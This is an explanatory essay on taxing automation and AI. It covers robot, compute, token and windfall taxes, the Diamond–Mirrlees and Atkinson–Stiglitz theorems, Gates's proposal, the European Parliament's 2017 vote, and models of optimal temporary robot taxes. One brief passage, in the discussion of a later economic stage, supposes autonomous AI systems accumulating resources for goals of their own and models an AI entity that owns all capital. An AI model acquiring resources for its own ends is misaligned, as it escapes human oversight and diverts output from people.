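# Taxing the gains from automation: what such taxes do, and whether sharing AI wealth keeps public consent

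## What automation taxes are, and what public consent means here

An automation tax is any tax whose burden rises when a firm replaces human work with machines or software. Economists discussed the idea for years as a tax on robots, and by 2026 it had reached the US Congress, state legislatures and AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces this shift in some detail. The debate is about whether a tax can share the gains if AI makes a country richer while many of its people lose work, and whether people would then accept more AI. Sharing the gains may not win that acceptance, because someone can want to tax AI companies heavily and still want them to stop.

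### What the taxes fall on

The proposals differ most in their tax base, meaning what they tax. Most of those listed in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) fall into a few groups.

A robot tax is a charge on buying or using machines that substitute for workers. For example, a warehouse owner might pay $5,000 a year for each picking robot. In the theoretical papers, "robots" includes software. A compute tax is a charge on the chips or computing time that developers use to train and run AI. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed something close to this, an excise tax on new data centers, which Gordon and Patel discuss in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. A token tax is a charge on AI use, counted in tokens, the small pieces of text or data that a model reads and writes. A 2026 House bill would create such a tax and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child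 care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

Other taxes fall on what the AI company earns. A revenue tax might take 3% of the company's sales, whether or not it makes a profit, while a windfall tax takes part of any profit above a set threshold. A levy on shares collects stock instead of cash. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill would impose a one-time tax of this sort on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, which is a state-owned fund that holds shares for citizens and may pay them dividends. A layoff tax falls on the employer, at perhaps $10,000 for each person dismissed. An employer that stops hiring and waits for staff to leave would owe nothing.

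Not all of these are strictly taxes on automation. A firm that replaces ten clerks with software buys more tokens, so a token tax makes replacing them more expensive. A one-time levy on an AI developer's shares is the same whether or not the firm replaces its clerks. But a token tax also charges people who have replaced nobody, such as students and hospital researchers.

### Displacement, task by task

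Displacement is the loss of work or wages when machines take over tasks that people did. Economists usually describe it in terms of tasks because machines rarely take over a whole job at once. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard version of this account.

An accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers and answers suppliers' questions. If software takes over the data entry, the firm needs fewer clerk-hours to process the same number of invoices, which by itself lowers the demand for clerks. But handling an account now costs less, so the firm may cut its prices and win more customers, which gives clerks more late payers to chase. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the software's entries or investigating the frauds it flags. Whether clerks as a group end up better or worse off depends on which of these effects is largest, and that can't be predicted from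 theory alone.

The historical record is fairly encouraging. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, point out that nineteenth- and twentieth-century machines replaced some human tasks while new sectors grew around them, and that the fears of the Luddites and of Keynes were exaggerated. They also describe a study of US online job postings from the 2010s, which found that firms whose work suited AI cut hiring for non-AI jobs, but found no overall effect on employment or wage growth. In those firms, displacement took the form of vacancies that never opened, which is one reason counting layoffs can miss it.

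That evidence mostly predates generative AI, and the longer history depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define transformative AI as machines able to do "virtually all economically valuable work". Such machines could do most of the new tasks as well.

### A worker, a machine and a tax

An imaginary firm that packs boxes can illustrate the terms economists use when they argue about these taxes. The firm can employ a worker for $50,000 a year, or buy a $100,000 machine that does the same work for $40,000 a year in power, repairs and wear. If similar investments pay 5%, the owner also needs to earn $5,000 a year on the $100,000. This is the *normal return*, what an investor needs in order to invest, and it brings the machine's full cost to $45,000 a year. Because rival firms still use workers, the going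 price for the packing is $50,000, so an owner who buys the machine makes $10,000 a year after the $40,000 in expenses. The $5,000 beyond the normal return is a *rent*.

Suppose the government charges $8,000 a year for using the machine. The full cost rises to $53,000, so the firm keeps the worker and the government collects nothing. The country continues to use $50,000 worth of labor for a job that $45,000 worth of machinery could do. The $5,000 difference is the *distortion*, the output lost because a tax changes what people or firms choose to do. A charge of $3,000 would have raised money without changing the firm's choice, because the machine would still have been cheaper than the worker. A tax of half the rent would also have raised money without changing the choice, since the owner would keep $7,500 and needs only $5,000. This is why many economists favor taxing rents, although a tax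 office cannot easily tell a rent from the late reward for a risky investment made years before.

The loss is $5,000 only if the worker would have found another job worth $50,000. If she would have stayed unemployed, the machine would have used $45,000 of resources to free labor that nobody then employed, so the tax that kept her at work did not reduce the country's output. Much of the disagreement among economists about automation taxes is about how often displaced workers stay unemployed, and for how long.

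*Incidence* means who ends up worse off because of a tax, regardless of who sends the payment. In the earlier example of the $3,000 charge, the price of packing stays at $50,000 while the rivals still use workers, so the owner pays the charge out of the rent. Once every rival has a machine, competition pushes the price down to full cost, which is now $48,000 instead of $45,000. Customers then bear the whole $3,000, even though the firm still sends the payment. Faivre and Cen add that passing the tax on to customers is sometimes the intention. A corrective tax, one set equal to the harm a choice does to others, works partly by raising prices so that people buy less of the harmful thing.

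### Why the state cares about labor's share

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, chiefly payroll and income taxes, according to Ramzanali. At the packing firm, payroll taxes on a worker who costs $50,000 come to roughly $7,000 a year at current rates, before any income tax. The machine's $10,000 of profit yields at most $2,100 at the 21% federal corporate tax rate. If the worker finds a similar job, the treasury loses nothing and gains up to $2,100. If displacement pushes down pay or employment across the economy, federal revenue can shrink while national output grows.

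AI companies do not currently fill the gap either. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

Still, there was no general decline in labor's share of income up to 2021. In most of the rich countries that Bastani and Waldenström examined, labor received between 70 and 90 percent of national income in 1995 and about the same in 2021. The share fell in the United States and appears to have risen in France, Italy and the United Kingdom. These figures exclude income spent replacing worn-out equipment, and the decline is steeper in series that include it. They also end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the last few years.

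Korinek and Lockwood worry about a later stage, when transformative AI may gradually erode two tax bases, labor income and human consumption. Sales taxes apply only to what people buy, so they would cover a smaller share of the economy's output if more of it went into building machines.

### Gates's argument and the European Parliament's refusal

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the best-known account of the revenue problem in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz (transcript in Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year pays income tax and social security tax on it. If a robot comes in to do the same thing, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." The money would help move people into work that needs human empathy and is always short of staff, such as looking after the elderly, teaching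 smaller classes and helping children with special needs.

When the interviewer asked whether this would discourage innovation, Gates did not deny it. He thought governments should be willing to slow adoption somewhat, because machines might become good enough for warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at about the same time, and the worst-hit communities would need help. He also said it would be bad if people came to fear innovation more than they welcomed it, and that taxation was a better answer than "just banning some elements of it".

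Gates wanted the tax to replace lost revenue, slow the change and calm the public, but these aims can conflict. The tax replaces revenue only if firms keep buying robots, as the packing firm does under the $3,000 charge. The $8,000 charge slows adoption because the firm stops buying, so it raises nothing. The analogy with workers is also incomplete, because the tax office can base a worker's tax on a wage and a robot has none. Gates returned to the proposal in August 2026, this time including AI tokens (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

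The European Parliament dropped the idea in the same month that Gates made it famous. European Sources Online's *Taxing The Robots?* traces the proposal to a draft report of May 2016 by Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg. Delvaux suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, as a basis for tax and social security contributions. The European Parliament's milder committee text of January 2017, *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), said only that a tax on a robot's work, or a fee for using one, "should be examined" as a way to support and retrain unemployed workers. The resolution that the full European Parliament adopted on 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), leaves that passage out.

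Members turned down a recommendation to look into a robot tax, though Insurance Journal (2017) and other outlets reported this as the rejection of the tax itself. Nobody had proposed a rate or a base. According to the Italian newspaper il manifesto, a call to debate a general basic income failed in the same session by 328 votes to 286, a much closer result than the one on the resolution as a whole. The resolution still asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to monitor job trends and the health of social security systems, but the Commission could decline if it gave reasons. The robotics industry welcomed the outcome. Delvaux, whom EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) quotes, complained that the center-right majority had "disregarded the concerns of our citizens". In 2017, South Korea cut a tax credit for automation equipment, a change that many writers call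 the first robot tax.

### What would count as consent

Delvaux appealed to citizens' concerns and Gates to their fears, but neither said what it would take for the public to agree. Public consent here means people's willingness to let AI development continue. People who invoke it may mean approval in opinion polls, the absence of effective resistance, or terms that people could reasonably accept.

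Polls are the easiest evidence of public consent to find, but they are also the easiest to misread. Pringle cites a Pew Research survey from August 2026 in which 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. People can expect this and still want AI to go ahead. Ramzanali collects polls on the taxes themselves. In one, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and spending the money on worker support. These polls measure support for a tax, not whether the same people would think better of AI once the tax existed. Some may have supported the tax because they want less AI.

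Resistance concerns what people do and whether it works. Consent in this sense holds when councils grant building permits, legislatures pass no moratorium and nobody with the power to stop a project uses it. Some signs of friction have already appeared. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah moved to limit data-center incentives or attach conditions to them. Resistance need not follow the polls. A national majority can dislike AI but have no way to act on that view, while a few hundred determined residents can delay a data center in a state mostly in favor.

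The idea of reasonable terms comes from the social-contract tradition in philosophy. It is a moral standard, so counting opinions or protests cannot settle whether an arrangement meets it. Terms are reasonable if the people who stand to lose would have no good grounds to refuse them, given what they know and what alternatives they have. If a town's only alternative to a small AI dividend is nothing, its residents may accept it quietly and even tell pollsters they are satisfied, even if the terms are unfair. People may also fiercely oppose a fair offer because they doubt that the payments will last. Nearly all the evidence on AI taxes and shared gains concerns poll answers and resistance, so it bears on fairness only indirectly, for instance when a study checks whether people understood the offer and believed the government would keep to it.

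## The case against taxing automation itself

Many economists who want to share the gains from AI would still leave automation untaxed. They would let firms choose the cheapest mix of workers and machines, then tax what people earn and spend, tax rents heavily, and use the money to help those who lost out. At the packing firm, dropping the $8,000 charge would leave the country $5,000 more to divide every year if the worker finds another job worth as much.

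The position is neutral on how much to redistribute. People who want very high taxes on the rich and people who want low ones can both hold that redistribution should not work through firms' choice of machines.

### Diamond and Mirrlees on production efficiency

The theory starts with *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971). Production is efficient when the economy cannot make more of one thing without making less of another or using more inputs. Economists already knew that efficient production was desirable in an ideal world where the government could give or take a fixed sum from each person regardless of what that person did. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that it usually remains desirable when the government has only ordinary taxes, which distort what people buy and how much they work.

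The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a government has set the best taxes it can, yet the economy still produces less than it could. The government could then pay every household a slightly larger grant. Households would buy a little more, which the economy could supply from its spare capacity, and they would be better off. The original taxes were therefore not the best available.

The argument extends to private firms because taxes can separate the prices households face from the prices firms face. The government can set household prices to suit its views on fairness and still leave firms with prices that lead them to produce efficiently. A tax on machines distorts firms' prices, as the $8,000 charge did, and so does a tax on steel, software or anything else one firm sells to another.

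The argument assumes that firms take market prices as given and that nobody keeps untaxed pure profits. If people did keep such profits, the prices that firms face would directly change household incomes. The argument also assumes that the government can tax every good at its own rate, including each kind of labor, so that a clerk's work and an engineer's can be taxed differently. Diamond and Mirrlees did not expect the result to hold if these taxes were limited. Large AI developers that set their own prices fit the first two assumptions poorly, but most of the later dispute about robots concerns the separate taxes on labor.

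### Atkinson and Stiglitz on what to tax

A 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz covers the household side. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) restates it as the benchmark case, in which people differ only in their ability to earn, a well-designed income tax can do all the redistributing, and extra taxes on particular goods add nothing. The theorem also requires that how much people work does not affect how they would divide a given budget among goods, a condition called weak separability.

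Under these conditions, a yacht tax redistributes no better than an income tax, even though rich people buy more yachts. Two people with the same after-tax income buy the same things, whatever their abilities, so the tax office learns nothing from yacht purchases that it can't learn from incomes. Suppose the government abolishes the yacht tax and raises income tax at each income level by just enough to leave people there as well off as before. Extra work still brings the same benefit, so nobody changes their hours. Buyers now face the true cost of yachts and get more out of each dollar, so the government can collect slightly more without hurting anyone. Kaplow's *On the Undesirability of Commodity Taxation* (2004) extended the result to income taxes that are not optimal.

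The argument applies to machines because somebody has to save to pay for them. If savings earn 5% a year and the government takes a fifth of that return, $100 saved for thirty years grows to about $324 instead of $432. Anything the saver buys then costs a third more than it would have without the tax. A tax on the normal return therefore taxes people for spending later rather than now, and under the theorem's conditions it is as wasteful as the yacht tax.

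The assumption that people differ only in earning ability is a problem because they also differ in what they own. That difference matters more if AI moves income from wages to capital.

### Taxing consumption as wages shrink

*Public finance in the age of AI* takes up this problem in two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still do the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood derive a ceiling on what a labor tax can raise. Let *a* be capital's share of income, and let *e* measure how strongly people cut their work when a tax takes more of their pay. The most that the tax can collect, as a share of output, is

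(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

The ceiling is half of output if *e* is 0.5, a common estimate, and capital's share is a third, roughly today's level. It falls to 18% when capital's share reaches 80%, and to just under 5% when it reaches 95%, even with a tax rate of 98%. As capital's share approaches one, the ceiling approaches zero. The dollar amount need not fall, since output might grow enormously, but a government would have a shrinking share of output with which to limit inequality.

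Korinek and Lockwood would move the tax burden to consumption. They prove that a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on wages and on the capital that people already own when the tax begins. A 25% consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20% tax on both. A worker who earns $50,000 and pays a 20% wage tax has $40,000 to spend. If she pays a 25% consumption tax instead, her $50,000 covers $40,000 of goods and $10,000 of tax. An investor with $500,000 in savings can likewise buy only $400,000 of goods. He can delay the tax by not spending, but the tax he eventually owes grows along with his savings, so the tax gives him no reason to spend sooner or later.

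A consumption tax lets the government tax existing wealth without discouraging new investment. An open levy on capital could do the same, but owners would call it expropriation and might expect another levy. The consumption tax is less visible, though an unexpected increase still takes part of people's existing savings, including those of retirees.

In the model, if an economy had no labor income, the government could keep raising the consumption tax and paying everyone an equal grant until people consumed nearly equal amounts, with no loss of output. Real consumption taxes are limited by evasion, black markets and people doing more for themselves at home. Where these limits keep the tax from rising further, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital as second best. They estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current US tax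 revenue. They would also heavily tax rents from land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can copy and market power in AI.

The same reasoning distinguishes between two taxes that are both called a token tax. A household that pays for a chatbot is consuming, while a bank that uses the same model to check loan applications is producing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax the household and exempt the bank. One of their reasons is that a tax on businesses' tokens cascades. If the bank's software supplier includes the tax on its tokens in its price, and the bank then pays tax on its own tokens, the borrower ends up paying both, and the total depends on how many firms handled the work. A value-added tax avoids this by crediting businesses for the tax on their inputs. Korinek disclosed an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and noted that the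 company had no input into the analysis.

A token tax on final users can raise money, but it hardly taxes automation, because a firm that replaces its clerks with software owes nothing on the tokens it uses. Many working-class voters told pollsters they wanted to tax corporations for replacing workers with AI, and a token tax on final users would not do that.

### When AI systems keep the output

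In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also use it, for example to build data centers and power plants for their own expansion. A few owners who already consume all they want might reinvest the rest, or autonomous systems might accumulate resources for goals of their own. Either way, taxes on wages and household purchases would miss most of the output.

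Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital, spends part of its output on its own ends and reinvests the rest. The government taxes what remains after that spending, and people live on the revenue. A higher tax rate gives people more today but slows the growth of the capital that will support them later. In the model, the best annual tax rate equals the human discount rate, which is how much less people value consumption for each year they must wait for it. Economists commonly put that rate at about 4%.

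The 4% rate sounds low because it applies to all of the AI's capital, not only its income. If $100 of capital would grow to $120 in a year, the tax would take 4% of the $120, or $4.80, which is about a quarter of the growth. The 4% result also depends on a simplifying assumption about preferences, under which the AI's productivity doesn't affect the best rate. In a version of the model where people are less willing to swap consumption today for consumption later, and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%.

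Korinek and Lockwood therefore oppose compute and robot taxes mainly in the first stage, and think they could be important in the second. Governments could use existing corporate taxes to collect the second-stage tax, but deductions for depreciation and interest leave most of the normal return on capital untaxed, and the second-stage tax would need to cover that return.

### Four taxes in one model

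A theorem can prove that a tax is wasteful without measuring how much the waste matters. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) estimates this with a model fitted to the US economy. The model has skilled workers, unskilled workers and capitalists. The capitalists make up 1% of the population and do all the saving. Automation capital, which covers both robots and AI, replaces unskilled workers but makes skilled workers more productive.

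Nakatani and Miyamoto raise the productivity of this capital by 50% and wait for the economy to settle. They then look for the best rate of each tax, holding the others fixed. Payments to unskilled workers rise or fall to balance the budget, but cannot go below zero.

| Tax | Rate before | Best rate | Gain in total welfare | Effect on unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | 0% | 0% | None | None |
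| Capital income tax | 2.2% | 0% | 0.13% | Loss |
| Tax on unskilled wages | 18.4% | 12.2% | 0.16% | Loss of 0.58% |
| Consumption tax | 5.3% | 3.8% | 0.33% | Loss of 1.58% |

The best robot tax is zero because the lost investment outweighs the value of the redistribution. Unskilled workers do gain from a robot tax at low rates, but they lose from every rate change in the table. Even a cut in their own wage tax hurts them, because it leads them to work more for lower pay and leaves almost no money for payments to them.

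The way Nakatani and Miyamoto add up welfare explains much of this. They convert each group's gain or loss into a percentage of its consumption, then average the percentages by population, so a 1% gain to a capitalist counts as much as a 1% gain to an unskilled worker. The consumption tax cut scores as the best reform although it hurts the unskilled, who are about 54% of the population. A government that cared more about the worst-off could reasonably choose differently. The zero rate on capital income also depends on Nakatani and Miyamoto's assumptions. They report that it becomes positive if capital and labor income start out taxed at the same rate.

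In the model, the best consumption tax rises as machines become closer substitutes for workers, while the best robot tax stays at zero. The baseline elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other, is 1.9, and the best consumption tax is then 3.8%. It rises to 44.5% at an elasticity of 5 and 63.1% at 20. The government pays the proceeds to unskilled workers, whose welfare rises by 76% and 127% respectively, while skilled workers lose more than half of theirs. So even when automation calls for redistribution on a huge scale, the model's results favor funding it with a consumption tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto also varied two taxes at a time and found no combination that left every group better off.

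### What compensation would cost

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result on that last point. In its model, workers who can build AI, such as machine learning engineers, gain the most as it improves. As AI gets cheaper, wages fall for workers whose tasks it can do. Because total output rises, a tax on the first group can compensate the second and still leave the first better off.

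The tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old income first rises and then falls as AI improves. Jackson and Kanik's formulas show this for an economy with equal numbers of engineers and displaced workers, all earning $50,000 at the start. Only the engineers build AI, and both groups are equally important in the rest of the economy. When AI is four times as productive as at the start, engineers earn $100,000 and displaced workers earn $25,000, so compensation takes 25% of an engineer's pay, which is the highest rate needed. When AI is a hundred times as productive, displaced workers earn $5,000, but engineers earn $500,000, so a 9% tax is enough.

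To give both groups the same income, the tax must take 37.5% of an engineer's pay at the fourfold point and 49.5% at the hundredfold point. The tax must keep rising to maintain equal incomes, whereas a government that promises only to prevent losses can eventually lower it.

Jackson and Kanik also study an AI monopoly and find that its early profits are smaller than displaced workers' losses, so a tax on those profits could not fully compensate the workers. In their simulation, a profit tax is enough by itself only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government must also tax the workers who gain, or the owners of other scarce inputs to AI, such as energy and land.

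These optimistic calculations rely on the strong assumption that everyone in the model works the same amount whatever the tax, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. If engineers responded to a 25% tax by working less, the government would need a higher rate to raise the same money.

### Versions in the US debate

American critics of AI taxes agree that the machines themselves should not be taxed but disagree about what to tax instead. At the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Gordon and Patel want to tax capital income more effectively. Their options include raising corporate and capital gains rates and ending the rule that exempts heirs from tax on gains made before they inherited. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers the federal debt projected for thirty years from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. The reduction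 is largest when income shifts from workers to capital, which suggests that displacement need not harm federal finances. Even in the best case, however, debt rises from 101% of GDP today to about 126%. Taxing the capital gains from AI at ordinary income rates would bring it below today's level.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, the Tax Foundation's Muresianu proposes introducing a value-added tax and letting companies deduct the full cost of investments at once, so that the corporate tax falls mainly on profits above the normal return. To help people change jobs, he would raise the cap on deductions for worker training. He would also weaken the rule that charges employers more for unemployment insurance after layoffs, because he thinks it makes them wary of hiring.

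In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, Michel (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute proposes taxing AI fortunes when their owners spend them. He would also end subsidies for data centers and the power plants that serve them, and cut income and payroll taxes along with public spending.

Only parts of these programs follow from the theorems. Gordon and Patel's higher taxes on capital income could fall on the normal return, which the standard theory would leave untaxed. Michel keeps the advice not to interfere with production but plans no new payments to people who lose their jobs. The theorems show that efficient production leaves more to share, but a worker who receives none of the extra has little reason to prefer it.

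### Taxing clerks and nurses separately

The main reply is that production efficiency requires taxing each kind of worker separately, which no government can do. An income tax depends on how much people earn, whatever their occupation, so a clerk and a nurse who each earn $50,000 pay the same, even though AI may halve the clerk's pay and raise the nurse's. The losers can also earn more than the winners. If a well-paid translator loses heavily while a lower-paid carer gains, a more progressive income tax would take money from the translator to help the carer.

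Jacquet and Lehmann (2025) state the condition precisely in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, allowing for firms with market power. Governments should keep production efficient if their taxes can offset the gains and losses from changes in wages and other input prices. To do that, the taxes must target the income of each input, including each kind of labor. Where they cannot, a tax on machines that replace clerks supports clerks' pay without affecting nurses' pay, which the income tax cannot do. That benefit may justify some lost output, and several economic models support a robot tax on these grounds.

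Defenders of the theorems can answer that people change occupations. *Direct or Indirect Tax Instruments for Redistribution* (Saez, 2002) found that both theorems fail in the short run, when workers' skills are fixed, but hold in the long run, when people choose their occupation by comparing after-tax pay. In the long run, a tax that keeps clerks' wages up also attracts people to clerical work, so the government does better with an income tax.

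How reassuring this is depends on how quickly people can change occupations. In Jackson and Kanik's model, retraining displaced workers as AI builders helps those who switch but does not narrow the pay gap for those left behind during the transition. A twenty-year-old choosing a course can avoid clerical work, but a fifty-five-year-old clerk probably can't leave it and may retire before the transition ends.

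## The case for a small, temporary tax during the transition

Several economists who accept most of the standard theory still favor a robot tax for a few decades because of workers like the fifty-five-year-old clerk. They want the tax to keep clerks' pay a little higher, because a smaller gap between clerks' pay and other people's makes it cheaper to help clerks through the income tax. They don't expect it to save many clerical jobs.

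### How a narrower pay gap helps redistribution

Suppose a clerk earns $25 an hour and an engineer earns $50. The clerk works 40 hours a week and earns $1,000. The government would like to top up the clerk's income, but it sees only what people earn, not their occupation or hours, so it has to offer the top-up to everyone who earns $1,000 a week. An engineer can earn that in 20 hours. If the top-up is generous enough, some engineers will cut their hours to claim it, and the government will lose the tax on the work they no longer do. This limits how much it can offer clerks.

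Now suppose a tax on office software raises the clerk's wage to $26 and lowers the engineer's to $48, because engineers get less done with less software. The clerk earns $1,040, and an engineer needs almost 22 hours to match it. Cutting back is now slightly less attractive to engineers, so the government can raise the top-up a little before they start reducing their hours to claim it. Economists call this narrowing of the wage gap *wage compression*.

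The best-known version of the argument is in *Should robots be taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022). The paper divides workers into routine, such as clerks, and non-routine, such as engineers. "Robots" covers anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive. In the simplest form of the model, a robot can do whatever a routine worker does, so firms won't pay routine workers more than a robot costs, tax included. A 1% tax on robots therefore raises routine wages by 1%. With parameter values fitted to US data, the same tax lowers non-routine wages by about 1.1%.

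The tax also wastes some output. Let *τ* be the tax rate and *α* the share of output that goes to non-routine workers. If everyone works the same hours as before, the part of net output that depends on non-routine workers shrinks to this fraction of its untaxed level:

(*τ* + *α*) / [*α*(1 + *τ*)^(1/*α*)].

With *α* at its US value of 0.48, a 1% tax loses about 0.01% of that output, a 5% tax loses 0.26% and a 10% tax loses 0.93%. Raising the tax from 1% to 10% narrows the pay gap about ten times as much but wastes more than eighty times as much output. So a very small tax does more good than harm if the government wants to help routine workers and some of them still have work, but the case for a large tax is much weaker.

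Production efficiency fails here because the government cannot tax clerks and engineers separately, which is the reason Jacquet and Lehmann give. Gates's worry about lost revenue does not apply, because automation raises total tax revenue in this model.

### A tax with an end date

In the full model, people work for four decades and then retire for two. Before they start work, they choose a routine or non-routine occupation, which they can never change. Learning non-routine work is harder for some people than for others. Robots get cheaper every decade, which lowers routine wages and raises non-routine ones. Guerreiro and colleagues fit the model to US pay and occupations between 1987 and 2017, then look for the income tax and robot tax that maximize total welfare.

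| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in 2018 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Starting in 2018, robot prices falling as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Starting in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

The main plan starts in 2018 and sets the rate at zero from 2048 onward. The tax applies to the purchase price, so a 5.1% rate would add a one-time charge of $5,100 to the packing firm's $100,000 machine. Guerreiro and colleagues also estimate that existing US taxes on equipment and software amounted to a 1.8% robot tax after the 2017 tax reform. Their plan would therefore nearly triple the existing tax for a decade, then lower it below the existing rate by 2038.

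The robot tax rate eventually reaches zero because younger people can still choose their occupations. In 2018 the workforce includes people who chose routine work years earlier. The government can support them generously without affecting anyone's choice of occupation, and the robot tax lowers the cost of doing so. But if younger people can count on generous support as routine workers, fewer of them will learn other skills. The plan therefore offers young routine workers little, and 88% of new workers choose non-routine occupations in the first decade, compared with 71% under existing taxes. The support is too small to tempt engineers to cut their hours to claim it, so narrowing the pay gap no longer helps. By 2048 everyone who chose an occupation before 2018 has retired.

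This plan is somewhat harsh, because it ends the tax while some routine workers are still badly off and keeps their support low to push other people into training.

The result is starker when progress is faster. If robot prices fall like computer prices, non-routine workers earn 1.36 times as much as routine workers in the first decade and 5.12 times as much in the third. Yet the robot tax almost disappears after the first decade, because the cheaper robots are, the more is lost by using fewer of them. Routine workers also work fewer hours in this version, so supporting their hourly pay helps them less.

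The plan depends on a promise that governments would be tempted to break. By 2038 there would be a new group of middle-aged routine workers who could not retrain, and a government that cared about them would want to bring the tax back. Young people who expected this would have less reason to train. In the table, a government making the best plan in 1988 would have promised a robot tax of zero from 2018 on, while one planning afresh in 2018 would choose 5.1%. The comparison is not exact, because the 2018 plan starts from the workforce that actual US policy produced, and the 1988 plan would have moved more people out of routine work. It still gives an idea of the temptation, because every new government has to plan for the workforce it inherits.

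The plan also assumes that the government can tax generations differently, so that an older clerk gets more help than a younger one with the same income. Under an ordinary income tax, any extra help for the older clerk would also go to the younger one, which would weaken the younger clerk's incentive to train.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a small, temporary robot tax yields a gain equal to 0.21% of consumption, compared with the best income tax and no robot tax. Older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, and older non-routine workers lose about as much.

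### Estimating the rate from wages

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2019) reach a similar rate with far fewer assumptions about occupations and skills. They argue that economists can work out the tax from how robots change pay at each point of the wage scale, without knowing why pay changes.

If installing one more robot widens the gap between high and low pay, the government could adjust the income tax to leave people at every pay level exactly as well off as before. To do this, it would have to take more of each extra dollar people earn, so they would work less and pay less tax. The best robot tax equals that lost revenue. It is a corrective tax because it makes the robot's buyer pay a cost that would otherwise fall on the treasury.

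As a share of the robot's price, the tax *t* is the average over the whole wage scale of

*m*(*z*) × *E*(*z*)/*R* × *e*/(1 + *e*) × *G*(*z*).

*z* is a position on the scale, and *m*(*z*) is the income tax rate on an extra dollar earned there. *E*(*z*)/*R* is the ratio of earnings at that position to spending on robots per worker. As in the previous section, *e* measures how strongly people cut their work in response to tax. *G*(*z*) is the percentage by which the pay gap between neighbors on the scale widens when the number of robots rises by 1%.

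If robots change everyone's pay in the same proportion, *G* is zero and so is the tax. The tax is also zero if there is no income tax, because there is then no income tax revenue to affect. The formula has no term for how much the government cares about equality, because that can be inferred from the income tax it has already chosen. People who think the existing income tax is far too weak therefore can't use the formula to find the robot tax they would want. Costinot and Werning derive other formulas for them, which require a view about whose welfare matters most.

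For *G*, they use Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots in US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Its main estimates are that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). The United States had roughly 1.2 robots per thousand workers in 2007, and total labor earnings were about 245 times what firms spent on robots.

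With these inputs, the best tax is 1% if *e* is 0.1, 2.7% if it is 0.3 and 3.7% if it is 0.5. This range comes entirely from trying three values of *e*, and uncertainty about what robots did to wages would widen it. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

Costinot and Werning also apply the formula to Chinese imports and get a tariff of only 0.03% to 0.11%. Imports changed relative wages about as much as robots did, but Americans spent roughly nine times as much on them, so each dollar spent on imports affected wages less. Likewise, if AI widened pay gaps as much as industrial robots did, but firms spent ten times as much on it, the best tax rate on AI would be a tenth of the rate on robots.

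The best tax on machines may also fall as automation increases. Costinot and Werning model an economy where machines always increase inequality and the government cares only about the worst-off. As the machines improve, inequality rises but the best tax on them falls. The best rate depends on how much one more machine widens the pay gap, and in this economy an extra machine widens it less when there are already many. The example shows only that this outcome is possible.

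They find no case for slowing invention. As long as the government can tax the use of machines, better machines give it more to share out, even if they also widen pay gaps.

### Models in which the tax lasts, or starts as a subsidy

Slavík and Yazici (2014) use the same wage-compression argument in *Machines, Buildings, and Optimal Dynamic Taxes*, but find that the tax should be permanent. In their model, workers are skilled or unskilled for life. Machines help skilled workers more, while buildings don't affect relative pay, so the government should tax income from machines but not from buildings. The best tax on income from machines starts at 27.6% and rises to 39.6% because the economy accumulates more machines, which would otherwise widen the pay gap further.

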